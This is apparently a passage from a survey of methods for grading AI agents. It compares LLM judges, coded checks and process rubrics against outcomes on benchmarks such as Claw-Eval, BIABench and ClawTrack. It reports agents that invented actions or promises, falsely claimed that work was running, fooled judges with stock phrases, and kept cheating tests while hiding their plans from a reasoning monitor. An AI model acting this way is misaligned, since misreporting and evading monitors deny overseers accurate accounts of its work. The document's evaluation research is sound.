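Shi and colleagues conclude that the judge can partly replace human graders. The kappas support this for architecture, but not for the two criteria with the most weight in the score, whether the code runs and whether it does what the user asked. On readability, the two human graders agreed no more often than chance. A kappa of exactly zero can arise when one grader gives everything the same grade, so the first step would be to rewrite the readability criterion.

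### What a judge misses when it reads only the reply

Evaluators often show a judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi used the simulated support desk described earlier to measure what such a judge misses. The test has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault. Each faulty run is a copy of a correct run with one edit, so nobody has to label the runs by hand. In four of the types, such as a refund without the eligibility check, the final reply is identical to the one in the correct run.

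Two of the judges ran on the same open-weight model, Qwen2.5 14B. One read the request and reply and decided whether the agent had handled the case well. The other read every step and had to check each one against the written procedure.

The reply-only judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs in each of the four types that left the reply unchanged. That looks like partial success, but it can't be, because the judge received exactly the same text for the faulty run and the correct one. It was simply suspicious of many replies. It flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs, including 13 of 17 ordinary full-price refunds. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

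$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their correct originals flagged}$$

For these four types, the reply-only judge's $\Delta$ is 0. The step-checking judge flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones, so its $\Delta$ is 1. But 100 correct runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of a company's runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's flags would be false alarms.

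The two judges differed in both what they were given to read and what they were told to do, so Mohammadi also tested the other two combinations. When the judge was given every step but told to assess only the reply, $\Delta$ was 0.69. It flagged every refund that was for an unauthorised amount or skipped the eligibility check, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent used the wrong tool. Telling a judge to check each step without giving it the steps did not help detect these faults. For this model, full detection required both the steps and an instruction to check them.

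The step-checking judge missed most of the promises that the agent invented in its replies. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented promise to its reply. The judge flagged all eight runs in which the agent promised a voucher, but only one of the other 42. In one run, the agent wrote that it had cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the log. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. A separate criterion for whether the reply matches the log might catch such claims, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

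A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults, the best rate of any judge, but it also flagged every correct run. A test of a judge therefore needs correct runs as well as faulty ones.

The step-checking judge did much worse on runs by a real agent. Mohammadi had an agent using the same Qwen model handle 60 cases, and the coded checks found faults in 13. The step-checking judge flagged only six of those 13, while the reply-only judge flagged 11. Of the 47 runs that the code had passed, the reply-only judge flagged 18 and the step-checking judge flagged four. In all seven faulty runs that the step-checking judge missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped and replied as if it had resolved the case. None of the planted faults looked like this, so perfect detection of planted faults is weak evidence about how well a judge detects the faults that agents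 make.

### Errors that judges share

An evaluator with few human grades might run several judges and trust a verdict when they agree. This helps only if the judges' errors are independent. Mohammadi had the step-checking judge grade each run three times, with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. This raised the time per run from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds without measurably improving accuracy. The majority missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases all three verdicts were wrong.

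The same text can also mislead judges built on different models. In one test by Flynt, an agent had to find out whether someone had created a page in a company's wiki on a certain date involving an employee named Jamie. The agent answered that there was no such page, citing a meeting and another page. The page did exist, but the agent had never opened it. Flynt showed the question and the agent's answer to Kimi K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, which scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85. Kimi credited the agent with checking all the wiki activity on that date, although the only evidence Kimi had was the agent's own account.

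This case shows how easily an agent's own account can persuade a judge that has no log to check it against. It isn't evidence against outcome checks, because a comparison with the known answer would have failed the run immediately.

Judges can also be too lenient, but this may not show in an average. On the two-point scale, Trace2Eval's judge graded code execution 0.16 points above the human reference and additional features 0.23 points below it. Across all 11 dimensions, the weighted difference was only 0.02. An agent strong on the leniently graded dimensions would gain an unfair advantage over one strong on the others.

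A judge may also favour models from its own family. Claw-Eval includes 38 consultations in which one model both plays the client and grades the agent. Ye and colleagues normally use Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles, but to test for favouritism they replaced it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and then GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of three agents every time, which they take as evidence against favouritism. But with 38 tasks, its 2.6-point lead under its own judging amounted to a single task. GPT-5.4 came second when it was the judge and last under the other two. The client changed along with the judge, so it is unclear which caused the shift. Until there are larger tests, it is safer to choose a judge from a family that isn't being compared, or to regrade a sample with a second family and see whether the ranking changes.

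### Training agents to satisfy a judge

A judge's errors matter more when developers use its scores as a training reward, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the score. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a model stopped solving its problems and wrote only opening phrases such as "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct answers.

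Rewarding an agent for a good process can also teach it to hide misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained an agent on coding tasks where it could cheat the tests. They penalised the agent when a judge found plans to cheat in its reasoning. With enough training, the agent still cheated but no longer wrote down its plans. A rubric that gives points for a sensible explanation could have the same effect, since an agent can improve the explanation without improving the work.

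Trace2Eval raises a milder version of the problem without any training. Shi and colleagues turned the judge's criticisms into instructions and let each agent revise its work. Scores rose by an average of 10.05 points across 19 combinations of model and harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code gained 19.28 points with the feedback and 5.78 when given only the original request again. Some repairs were real, such as missing pages and forms that the agent added to one application and a browser test confirmed were working. But the judge whose scores were used to produce the feedback also graded the revisions, so part of the gain may come from suiting that judge's preferences. Blind human grades of the revised work would show how much.

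Developers can check whether an agent is gaming the model judge by keeping a second judge or a set of human grades out of training. If the training score keeps rising while the held-out grades don't, the agent is probably learning to exploit the judge's errors. A second judge with the same errors won't reveal this, so at least some of the held-out grades should come from people.

### Process checks written as code

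Code avoids many of these problems because an agent can't persuade it. Claw-Eval uses code wherever its authors could write a rule, and leaves qualities such as clear writing to a judge. It collects three kinds of evidence:

- an execution trace, which lists every tool call and its result;
- service logs, in which simulated services such as email or a calendar record each request they receive;
- a snapshot of the files and other results at the end of the run.

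The trace and service logs stay outside the agent's environment, so the agent can't edit them. The grading scripts are added to that environment only after the agent has stopped.

Of the 300 tasks, 86 have rules against particular actions, such as deleting a scheduled job that the request doesn't cover. There are 125 of these rules in total, and breaking one sets the whole score to zero. In one task, an email tells the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people with that surname. An agent gets zero if it writes to any of them without asking, and nine of 14 models did this in all three attempts.

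Ye and colleagues tested whether a model judge could do the same job. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcripts of more than 2,000 runs by five agents, along with the grading program's source code. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the coded rules had found. When it also got the complete service logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs. In a larger comparison covering all 14 models, it missed 37 of 96 violations.

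Two people then reviewed the 12 disputed cases without knowing which grader had flagged them, and their final verdict matched the code's in all 12. They also reviewed 50 cases in which neither grader had found a problem, and confirmed that 48 had none. However, the judge had to grade each run in a single call, and a stronger model or a separate call for each rule might have done better. Even so, a program can search a log for a forbidden call, so there is no good reason to use a judge for that check.

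Flynt's GroundEval uses code to check whether an agent was entitled to use the evidence behind its answer. In one kind of question, the agent must determine what an employee could have known on a given date. For each document the agent opened, the code compares the document's date with the given date and its location with the employee's access rights. If a fraction $v$ of the agent's tool calls break such rules, GroundEval multiplies the score by $(1-v)^2$, so an agent that breaks them in half of its calls keeps a quarter of its score.

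In one question, the agent had to decide whether Patty, who worked in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The only record was a meeting transcript that her role didn't allow her to open. The agent noticed that Patty had attended another meeting with both colleagues, inferred that she could read transcripts and answered yes. The code counted seven violations. But the code applies whatever definition its author chose. If Patty had attended the design discussion, she would have known about it, but a rule based only on access rights would still return "no".

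Someone still has to write the rules. GroundEval drafts them by recording a run and listing the tools and documents the agent used, and a person corrects the draft. The draft omits any check that the recorded agent never needed to make, so Flynt recommends recording several representative runs.

### Which criteria code can decide

Code can grade a criterion when the run leaves a reliable record of the event in question and the rubric's author can state in advance which records count as a pass. In the gene example, a program can confirm that the agent computed quality measures before it compared the groups. It can also detect a document opened without permission, or a refund that doesn't match the authorised amount. It can't detect evidence that reached the agent without a recorded tool call, such as text that a developer pasted into the agent's instructions.

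The second condition is harder to meet, because a rule can reject sound work that its author didn't foresee. Mohammadi wrote a rule that required the support agent's tool calls to follow a set sequence. It caught all 50 planted wrong-tool errors and passed every correct scripted run. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real agent runs that the other coded checks had passed, so coded checks need testing on varied correct runs too.

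A model judge or a person has to decide whether a reason fits the data, whether an unfamiliar method is sound and whether a report explains its limits clearly. Many criteria combine such judgments with facts that code can check. In the gene task, for example, a program can confirm that a correction function ran on all 20,000 p-values and pass the judge the lines of the report that mention significance. The judge then only has to decide whether those lines rely on the corrected values, which is a much narrower question than whether the statistics were sound. An expert can check the judge's answer in a minute or two.

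## Whether process scores track correct results

A model judge can agree with experts on every criterion of a rubric and still give high scores to runs with wrong results, because the criteria may have little to do with what made those results wrong. Four benchmarks from 2026 scored the same runs on both process and outcome. In all four, runs with better process scores tended to have better results, but the correlation was too weak to infer one from the other.

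### Two ways to measure the link

The Pearson correlation, $r$, is 1 if two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 if there is no straight-line trend, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so an $r$ of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation.

If the outcome is a pass or a fail, the *area under the curve* (AUC) is easier to interpret. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing run has a higher process score than a randomly chosen failing run, with a tie counting as half. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect predictor would give 1. For AgentLens, the AUC was about 0.77. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) computes the AUC separately within each task, so that giving higher scores on easy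 tasks does not in itself raise a rubric's AUC.

The gene example shows how sound grading can produce a weak correlation. Suppose four runs score 9 out of 10 on the rubric and pass the outcome check, while four others score 6 and fail it. Both $r$ and the AUC are 1. Adding Run A, which scores 6 and passes, and Run B, which scores 9 and fails, lowers $r$ to 0.6 and the AUC to 0.8. If the original eight runs were joined by four runs like A and four like B, $r$ would be 0 and the AUC 0.5, even though every rubric score and outcome result is correct.

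### What the four benchmarks measured

In *BIABench*, six agents running the same model each attempted 16 analyses of microscope images three times. Safety filters blocked six runs, which left 282. The outcome score compares the agent's files with ground truth from the original studies, for example by measuring how well its cell outlines overlap the correct ones. For the process score, Claude Sonnet 5 answers between 49 and 75 yes-or-no questions about how the agent did and reported the analysis. The correlation between the two scores was 0.29, and it fell to 0.09 without the runs whose outcome scores were close to zero. Leaving out the worst runs narrows the range of outcomes, which tends to lower a correlation anyway, but the process score was still hardly any help in telling a mediocre result from a good one.

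A poor judge could also have caused the weak correlation, so a cell biologist graded 20 of the runs without seeing the judge's decisions. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.67 on the items both decided. The judge passed 27% of the items the biologist failed and failed 7% of those the biologist passed. The biologist's process scores correlated with outcomes at −0.03, compared with 0.28 for the judge's scores on the same 20 runs. The 95% interval for the biologist's correlation runs from −0.48 to 0.31, so the true correlation could be weakly positive but is unlikely to be strong. A more accurate judge would therefore probably not have produced a strong correlation.

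LatchBio, a biology software company, built two benchmarks with stricter outcome checks. Agents get raw or nearly raw data and must reach a specific biological conclusion, which a program compares with an answer key in a fixed vocabulary. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* introduced SpatialBench-Long, which has 24 tasks about where genes are active in a tissue. In one task, the agent must work out which gene programs distinguish the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its distant metastases. Fifteen combinations of model and harness produced 1,080 runs, and four model judges scored 792 of them against rubrics of chokepoints. *scBench-Long* has a similar design and uses 21 tasks on single-cell measurements.

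Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, tested 21 models on 320 tasks from eight areas such as finance, law and travel. Their judge scores every turn of a run:

$$s_t = g_t\,(0.4\,e_t + 0.4\,i_t + 0.2\,v_t)$$

Here $g_t$ measures whether the agent works toward the right goal in turn $t$, $e_t$ how efficient the turn is, $i_t$ how well the agent uses the available information, and $v_t$ whether it checks its results. If the agent pursues an irrelevant goal in a turn, that turn scores zero, even if it is efficient. The process score is the average of the scores for all turns.

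| Benchmark | Runs with both scores | Runs that passed | Average process score, passing and failing runs | $r$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BIABench* | 282 | no pass mark | – | 0.29 | – |
| SpatialBench-Long | 792 | 5.9% | 72.2% and 45.8% | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| *scBench-Long* | 1,067 | 11.7% | 75.9% and 58.7% | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| ClawTrack | over 16,000 | varies by model | – | 0.47 | about 0.75 (estimate) |

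ClawTrack's process scores look like much the best predictor, but the correlations are not directly comparable. With a pass-or-fail outcome,

$$r = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{pass}} - \bar{x}_{\text{fail}}}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where the two $\bar{x}$ are the average process scores of passing and failing runs, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the process scores and $p$ is the share of runs that pass. The square root is 0.5 when half the runs pass and only 0.24 when 5.9% do. If half of the SpatialBench-Long runs had passed, with the same averages and the same spread among passing and failing runs, $r$ would have been about 0.46 instead of 0.24.

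The AUC doesn't depend on the pass rate in this way. Wu and colleagues report a gap of 0.945 standard deviations between the scores of successful and failed runs, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75 if both groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread. By that estimate, the ClawTrack scores separate good runs from bad ones about as well as the LatchBio benchmarks' scores do.

The ClawTrack figures may also be higher partly because the two scores overlap. In a task on reconciling sales records, the process rubric for the last turn covers whether the report is complete and its totals agree, which are properties of the result. A model also assigns part of the outcome score, so the two scores could share some errors.

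Rubrics that grade only the finished work can track outcomes more closely than process rubrics do. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), rubric scores for software patches predicted, with an AUC of 0.886, whether the patches would pass hidden tests. Those rubrics and the tests were applied to the same patches, whereas a process rubric also gives marks for work that may never affect the result.

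### Why the link is weak

One reason process scores can fail to track correct results is that they often fall in a narrow range. Almost no run in *BIABench* scored below 0.5 on process, while outcome scores ranged from 0 to nearly 1. The rubric gives its critical items three times the weight of its minor ones, but the biologist who graded the runs failed them on only 4% of the critical items, compared with 44% of the minor ones. The critical items therefore do little to explain why some runs got wrong results.

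Many of the items that runs failed don't affect the result. Of the 20 runs the biologist graded, all lacked a gallery comparing different settings, 17 lacked a draft figure legend and 15 lacked a scale bar. These omissions inconvenience a reader but don't change a cell count. Changing the weights didn't help. The score's correlation with the outcome was 0.08 using only the critical items and 0.02 using only the items specific to each kind of task.

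A process rubric can miss the step that determines whether the result is correct. In one run, the agent Codex had to count bright spots of a protein in cell nuclei. It used a standard method, documented it well and scored 0.87 on process. But it found an average of 1.2 spots per nucleus in the unmutated samples, where the reference analysis found 36, and its outcome score was 0.02. Its detector accepted isolated spots and discarded the dense clusters that contained most of the spots. The agent had set the detector's thresholds once and never checked them against the images.

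One of the rubric's dozens of items covers whether the agent estimated its parameters from the images instead of using defaults. The judge agreed with the biologist on this item in only a quarter of the runs where both gave an answer, the lowest rate among the 12 items that runs failed most often. *BIABench* reports that the judge tended to give credit for such choices because of how the agent described them.

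A late mistake can also ruin the result while barely lowering the process score. If an agent scores 0.8 on each of its first 19 turns and 0 on the 20th, its average in ClawTrack is 0.76. One agent in *BIABench* wrote a complete analysis program, said the program was still running and would produce the required files, and ended its turn. Nothing was running by then, and the files never appeared. The agent's process score was 0.80 and its outcome score was 0.

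Agents on the LatchBio benchmarks often did most of the analysis and then drew the wrong conclusion. In one *scBench-Long* task, the agent must decide whether a single family of signals dominates communication between human and monkey cells in embryos that contain both. No family does, but agents often named the one with the most recorded interactions, and only 2 of 50 runs passed. An agent can load the data correctly, separate the species and find real signals before making this mistake.

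Pooling tasks of different difficulty can make the correlation between process and outcome scores look stronger or weaker than it is within any one task. It looks stronger if hard tasks lower both scores, and weaker if they lower only the outcome score. The second pattern probably affected *BIABench*, where 45 of the 105 rubric items apply to every task, while the average outcome score on the hardest task was at most 0.10 for every agent and model.

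To test whether task difficulty affects the correlation between process scores and outcomes, SpatialBench-Long subtracts each task's average from both. It uses a finer outcome measure than pass or fail for this test. The paper calls the measure a pass rate over repeated runs, but it must include partial credit, because it was above zero for 275 runs and the 47 passes could account for at most 141 of them. The correlation was 0.36 before the subtraction and 0.34 after it, so task difficulty explains little of the correlation or of its weakness in this benchmark.

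Noise in the process scores lowers the correlation too. The judge's and the biologist's process scores for the 20 *BIABench* runs had a correlation of 0.54. If both were equally noisy and their errors were independent, removing the noise would raise the correlation with the outcome from 0.29 to $0.29/\sqrt{0.54}$, or about 0.39. On SpatialBench-Long, the four judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another, so the same correction would raise the correlation with the outcome only from 0.24 to 0.25. The correction does not account for errors that the judges share.

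### Two readings of a weak correlation

The *BIABench* team concludes that without ground truth, process scores can't show whether a run was correct. LatchBio takes a similar position in *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, which describes rubric judges as "diagnostic instruments". On this reading, the weak correlation is a reason not to substitute process scores for ground truth.

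Wu and colleagues see disagreement between process scores and outcomes as a reason to measure both. They argue that process quality is a separate property of a run and that its score should not simply follow the outcome. BiomniBench's case for process grading implies the same thing, since a rubric that exposes lucky answers has to mark down runs that the outcome check passes.

That argument assumes that an outcome check is available. In most real research, nobody knows the right answer, so a process score that always matched the outcome would be very useful for deciding which results to trust. Evidence from *BIABench* indicates that current rubrics can't provide such a score.

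A low correlation between process scores and outcomes doesn't show that the process score measures anything useful, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero with outcomes. Anyone who claims that the process score has value of its own has to show that it predicts something else people care about.

In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for known software bugs. Before a bug is fixed, a developer can see only whether the new test runs and whether it fails on the faulty code. A useful test must also pass once the bug is fixed and keep failing if only unrelated code changes. Only 208 of the 1,255 runs produced such a test. The researchers asked how much a process score improves predictions of this hidden result when the visible result and the run's cost are already known.

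Judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters did not clearly improve the prediction. A judge with 32 billion parameters raised the AUC by 0.050, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 0.081. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how many times it ran a test, provided most of the same information. When the prediction already included eight such counts, the large judge raised the AUC by only 0.020, and the evidence for that gain was borderline. All the agents and judges were small open-weight models, so a stronger judge might add more.

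In the same experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter judge the visible result, and its AUC for predicting the hidden result rose by 0.103. Some of a process score's apparent predictive power can therefore come from the judge having the visible result.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether process scores help select training data, which the AgentLens team did not do. They trained three models on 5,000 runs with correct outcomes, chosen either at random or for their high process scores. The models trained on the high-scoring runs did better on new tasks. The smallest model's average outcome score was 0.410, compared with 0.326 when it was trained on random runs, and the largest model's was 0.637, compared with 0.551. The outcome check alone could not have been used to select the high-scoring runs, since every training run had a correct outcome. However, those runs may have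 differed in other ways. For example, more of them may have come from the strongest of the models that produced the runs.

### Certifying a single result

None of the four benchmarks supports accepting a result because its process score is high. The *BIABench* biologist gave process scores between 0.74 and 0.82 to five runs with outcome scores below 0.1. On *SpatialBench-Long*, only 34.2% of the runs in the top tenth by rubric score passed, though that is almost six times the overall rate. On *scBench-Long*, 47 of the 106 runs in the top tenth passed.

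The scores are more useful for deciding which runs to examine first. Only about 3% of the SpatialBench-Long runs with scores outside the top tenth passed, so an expert with time to check a few dozen runs would find many more correct runs by starting with the highest scores. The ranking is much less informative among lower-scoring runs because their pass rates did not rise steadily with the score.

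ClawTrack uses the process score only to reject results. A run needs an outcome score of at least 0.75 and a process score of at least 0.60, and Wu and colleagues report that the second requirement filters out 21.2% of passes as lucky. That share must depend heavily on the cutoff, because the ten best models on the tasks without images or video had average process scores between 0.58 and 0.67.

The process score can also fall for reasons that don't make a result less trustworthy. In one run, the agent opened an irrelevant web page, then found the right source, cross-checked it and answered correctly. That detour reduced its average from 0.78 to 0.66. A second detour with an equally low score would have reduced the average to 0.58, and ClawTrack would have failed a correct and well-supported answer.

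### Ranking agents

Rankings based on pass rates are unreliable when few runs pass. The three best combinations of model and harness on SpatialBench-Long each passed 8 of 72 runs, which puts their true success rates at about 6% to 20%. An agent that passed four runs could easily be just as good. The rubric gives a much denser signal, since 94.2% of the judged runs had an average score above zero, while only 5.9% passed.

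Frequent nonzero scores don't by themselves make a rubric informative. On scBench-Long, 1,066 of 1,068 runs had a rubric score above zero, which shows only that agents did something right in almost every run. Rubric points help rank agents if they reflect skills that lead to correct results, but on these benchmarks they partly reflected something else. Gemini 3.5 Flash had one of the best pass rates on SpatialBench-Long but averaged only 46.5% on the rubric. GPT-5.4 passed half as many runs in the same harness but averaged about 63%.

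SpatialBench-Long found that rubric scores still differed by model after adjusting for the task and the quality of the final answer, from 26.8 points below the expected score to 11.6 points above it. All four judges ranked the models in broadly the same order, but the judges and the models with the highest rubric scores all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Those models may do better analyses, or the judges may favour a familiar style.

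Among the six agents in *BIABench* that ran the same model, Agentic-J had the best average process score but the second-worst average outcome. In ClawTrack, by contrast, the published averages for process and outcome correlate at about 0.93 across the 20 models that attempted its tasks that had no images or video. This is twice the correlation for single runs. Averaging over hundreds of runs removes much of the luck that separates Run A from Run B. The overlap between the two ClawTrack scores may also contribute to the higher correlation, since averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every run by the same model.

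*RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) compared four coding harnesses running the same model and also found a link between average process and outcome scores, but the correlation across runs within a single harness was not statistically significant. Agent-Rigor averaged 0.53 on process and 0.83 on outcome, while the other three averaged 0.39 to 0.41 on process and 0.64 to 0.72 on outcome. This is weak support for ranking by process, because the apparent link between harnesses depends on Agent-Rigor alone. The researchers also co-developed Agent-Rigor, and their benchmark rewards the planning that Agent-Rigor enforces.

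### Diagnosing failures

The studies most strongly support using process evaluation to diagnose failures, because diagnosis doesn't require the total process score to predict the outcome. Reviewers of 75 SpatialBench-Long runs found that OpenAI and Anthropic models most often failed at the final decision, after doing most of the analysis. Gemini models often compared the wrong groups of cells, while models from xAI and Kimi tended to do shallow analyses. A check that returns only "fail" doesn't distinguish between these problems, which would need different fixes.

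In ClawTrack, checking results was the weakest of the four qualities across models. Scores for it were already low on easy tasks and only slightly lower on hard ones, which suggests that poor checking is more a habit than a response to difficulty. A developer can try to change that habit without knowing whether any particular answer was right.

The individual answers in *BIABench* are also more useful than their total. The biologist could tell in 17 runs whether the agent had checked for overexposed pixels before measuring brightness, and in 16 of them it had not. Overexposure can make the brightest structures look dimmer than they are, so the missing check is worth fixing even in runs whose results happened to be good.

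Disagreement between process and outcome scores can also reveal faults in the benchmark. SpatialBench-Long interprets the low rubric scores of Gemini 3.5 Flash as a sign that the rubrics or the answer keys might be too rigid. If some passing runs skipped a supposed chokepoint and were still sound, it was not a chokepoint. If some failing runs made every decision well, the answer key may exclude a valid conclusion. An expert has to read the runs to check for these faults, but can use the disagreements between scores to choose which runs to read.

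## Choosing and combining the two kinds of grading

An evaluator who has both an outcome result and a process score for every run has to decide how much each should count. Several publications from 2026 give advice on this. Their advice seems more contradictory than it is, partly because it concerns different tasks.

### What the published advice covers

Anthropic advises in its guide that "it's often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took." This advice concerns checks that require particular tool calls in a particular order. Anthropic found them too rigid because agents regularly find valid routes that the check's designer didn't expect. Anthropic still accepts process grading in some cases. It recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, and says it is often useful to grade the transcript of a coding run as well as test the code. Its sample evaluation for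 a customer-service agent requires certain tool calls: the agent has to verify the customer's identity, and its refund must not exceed $100.

In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that outcome scores are not enough in fields such as medicine, finance and law, where they also want evidence that the agent followed an approved procedure. They propose that experts write a *compliance checklist* of yes-or-no questions about the procedure for each task, and that a model judge answer the questions from the full trajectory.

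They tried this on 20 research questions with 133 checklist items. One question asked how many points the drivers over 28 scored in a particular Formula One race. An agent running GPT-4.1 answered correctly and got 84 out of 100 for compliance. It lost the other 16 points for adding up the drivers' points itself instead of using a code tool. GPT-4.1-mini got 97 for compliance but gave a wrong answer because it didn't identify the right drivers, an error that lowered its score by at most 3 points. A third model, o3-mini, got only 25. It never looked up the race calendar, picked the wrong race and then wrote as if it had run code when it hadn't.

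The o3-mini run is a good reason to read trajectories, since an invented tool call is a fault in any field. The 16-point deduction is closer to what Anthropic warns about. Gritta and colleagues gave tool use a high weight to protect the integrity of the information, and they leave the weights to experts in each field. A hospital might reasonably want a program to calculate every drug dose, even if the model usually gets the arithmetic right. But in a trivia question about motor racing, the method of addition probably shouldn't count for more than choosing the right drivers.

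The two positions therefore conflict mainly over runs that reach a correct result by a route the evaluator neither approved nor prohibited. Anthropic would usually accept the route, while Gritta and colleagues would deduct marks for leaving the procedure. However, Gritta and colleagues also recommend reading any run whose two scores diverge, partly because the agent may have found a new valid route. Anthropic gives an example from τ²-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight. The run failed the benchmark's check. Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer, though the airline might disagree.

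Gritta and colleagues also expect better compliance to lead to more correct answers, so they treat a missing correlation as a warning sign. In their own study, o3-mini scored 44 for compliance and answered 40% of 15 GAIA questions correctly, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 70 and answered 33% correctly. The weak correlations on *BIABench* and the LatchBio benchmarks suggest that this kind of mismatch is common, so an evaluator who followed this advice would have many runs to read.

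*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a single correct output "proves nothing". That goes too far for the gene task, where a random guess would be right once in 40,000 attempts. An agent that answers correctly almost certainly didn't guess at random, though it may have remembered the answer or, as in Run A, reached it through a flawed analysis.

In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) classifies rubrics on four independent axes: evaluation surface, verification mechanism, scoring semantics and criterion origin. For the criterion that the agent must correct for running thousands of tests, the surface is the agent's code and results, the mechanism is a person or a model judge, the scoring is 0, 1 or 2 points, and the origin is an expert's list of valid corrections. Deciding to grade the process settles only the evaluation surface, so two process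 rubrics can still differ on the other three axes.

Steunebrink wants benchmarks to produce diagnostic information as well as an average score. He also recommends testing a rubric with human judges and with *control submissions*, which are work submitted to check the grading. Runs A and B would make good control submissions for the gene task. Before testing any agents, an evaluator can score both runs and see whether the chosen rule ranks them in the order that suits the evaluation's purpose.

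### Rules for combining the scores

The two scores stay separate if the outcome check covers the reported gene and direction, and the process score covers the first five subtasks, which are together worth 9 points. Run A passes the outcome check and has a process score of 5/9, or 0.56. Run B fails the check but has a process score of 1.

An evaluator can report the two scores side by side. Readers can then see which run is better on each score and choose according to their needs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applies a similar idea to τ²-bench, with people judging each run on three separate axes. If an agent confirms a customer's request correctly but applies it to the wrong item, the run gets a "yes" for policy compliance and a "no" on the other two axes. A single score would hide that difference. But separate scores don't produce a ranking, so anyone who has to pick one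 agent still needs a rule for choosing.

A *weighted sum* gives the outcome a share $\lambda$ of the total:

$$\text{score} = \lambda \cdot \text{outcome} + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{process}$$

With equal shares, Run A gets 0.78 and Run B gets 0.50. The runs tie when $\lambda$ is 4/13, or about 31%, and Run B ranks first if the outcome counts for less. The outcome's share was 10% in the original ten-point rubric, so Run B ranked first there.

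Shi and colleagues report that experts set the weights in Trace2Eval's total score at 50% for accuracy, 35% for code quality and 15% for user experience. A program with no marks for accuracy could therefore still get half the total if it earned full marks for code quality and user experience.

Gates prevent this. *FrontierPhysics* has 56 tasks that physicists built from their own research, and the agent must submit numerical results and a scientific paper. Code compares the numbers with reference values, and a model judge applies a rubric to the paper and the trajectory. Some of the criteria are *blockers*, which the benchmark treats as essential to scientific validity. The others measure quality, and each scores 0, 1 or 2. The final score is

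$$S = \begin{cases} 100 \cdot \dfrac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2\sum_i w_i} & \text{if the numbers are right and the run passes every blocker} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the sums cover only the quality criteria, and $w_i$ and $s_i$ are the weight and score of criterion $i$. Run B would get 0 for its wrong answer, however good its analysis. Run A would get 0 too if the correction for thousands of tests were a blocker. The gated score in the study of corrupt successes follows the same principle, but it has no quality score for the runs that get through.

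Blockers reject many runs with correct numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 45.8% of its runs and also passed the blockers in 27.4%, the best result of any model. The figures for Gemini 4 Argon were 31.5% and 8.3%. Blockers rejected about three quarters of Gemini's numerically correct runs, compared with two fifths of Opus 5.5's. The judge was an OpenAI model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also lost about two fifths, so favouritism is probably not the main explanation for the difference.

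The quality criteria made much less difference for the leading model. It passed 27.4% of its runs and averaged 26.0 over all of them, so the passing runs averaged about 95 out of 100. Its overall score therefore mostly reflects how often it passed the gates.

A gate can also apply to only one branch of a rubric tree. In *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, failing a critical criterion zeroes the score of the branch directly above it, while other criteria allow partial credit. Suppose that removing bad samples and correcting for thousands of tests were critical criteria in the gene example's tree, which has branch weights of 5, 4 and 1. Run A would lose all its marks for data preparation and statistics and score 0.10, while Run B would still score 0.90. *CAP* uses a language model to label criteria as critical, so anyone who copied this method would need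 to check the labels carefully.

### When every criterion is a gate

*All-or-nothing grading* passes a run only if it satisfies every criterion. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) uses it for everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. A model judge grades 90 of the benchmark's 100 tasks against rubrics that cover correctness and safety. Runs A and B would both fail under all-or-nothing grading.

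The rule makes sense for someone who needs a ready-to-use result. It requires no weights, and a correct answer can't offset a harmful step. In ShellBench, 26,151 runs met every correctness criterion, but 2,589 of them (9.9%) failed a safety criterion. An average would have given many of those runs high scores.

However, all-or-nothing grading treats small and large failures alike. In one task, the agent had to find a restaurant that all the guests could reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that supported its choice. Of 531 runs, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. 331 runs failed only because they didn't name all the required files, and got the same grade as a run that recommended a restaurant closed for a private event. The user had asked the agent to name the files, so a deduction was fair. But someone who saw only the pass rate of 28.6% would probably think agents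 were bad at choosing restaurants.

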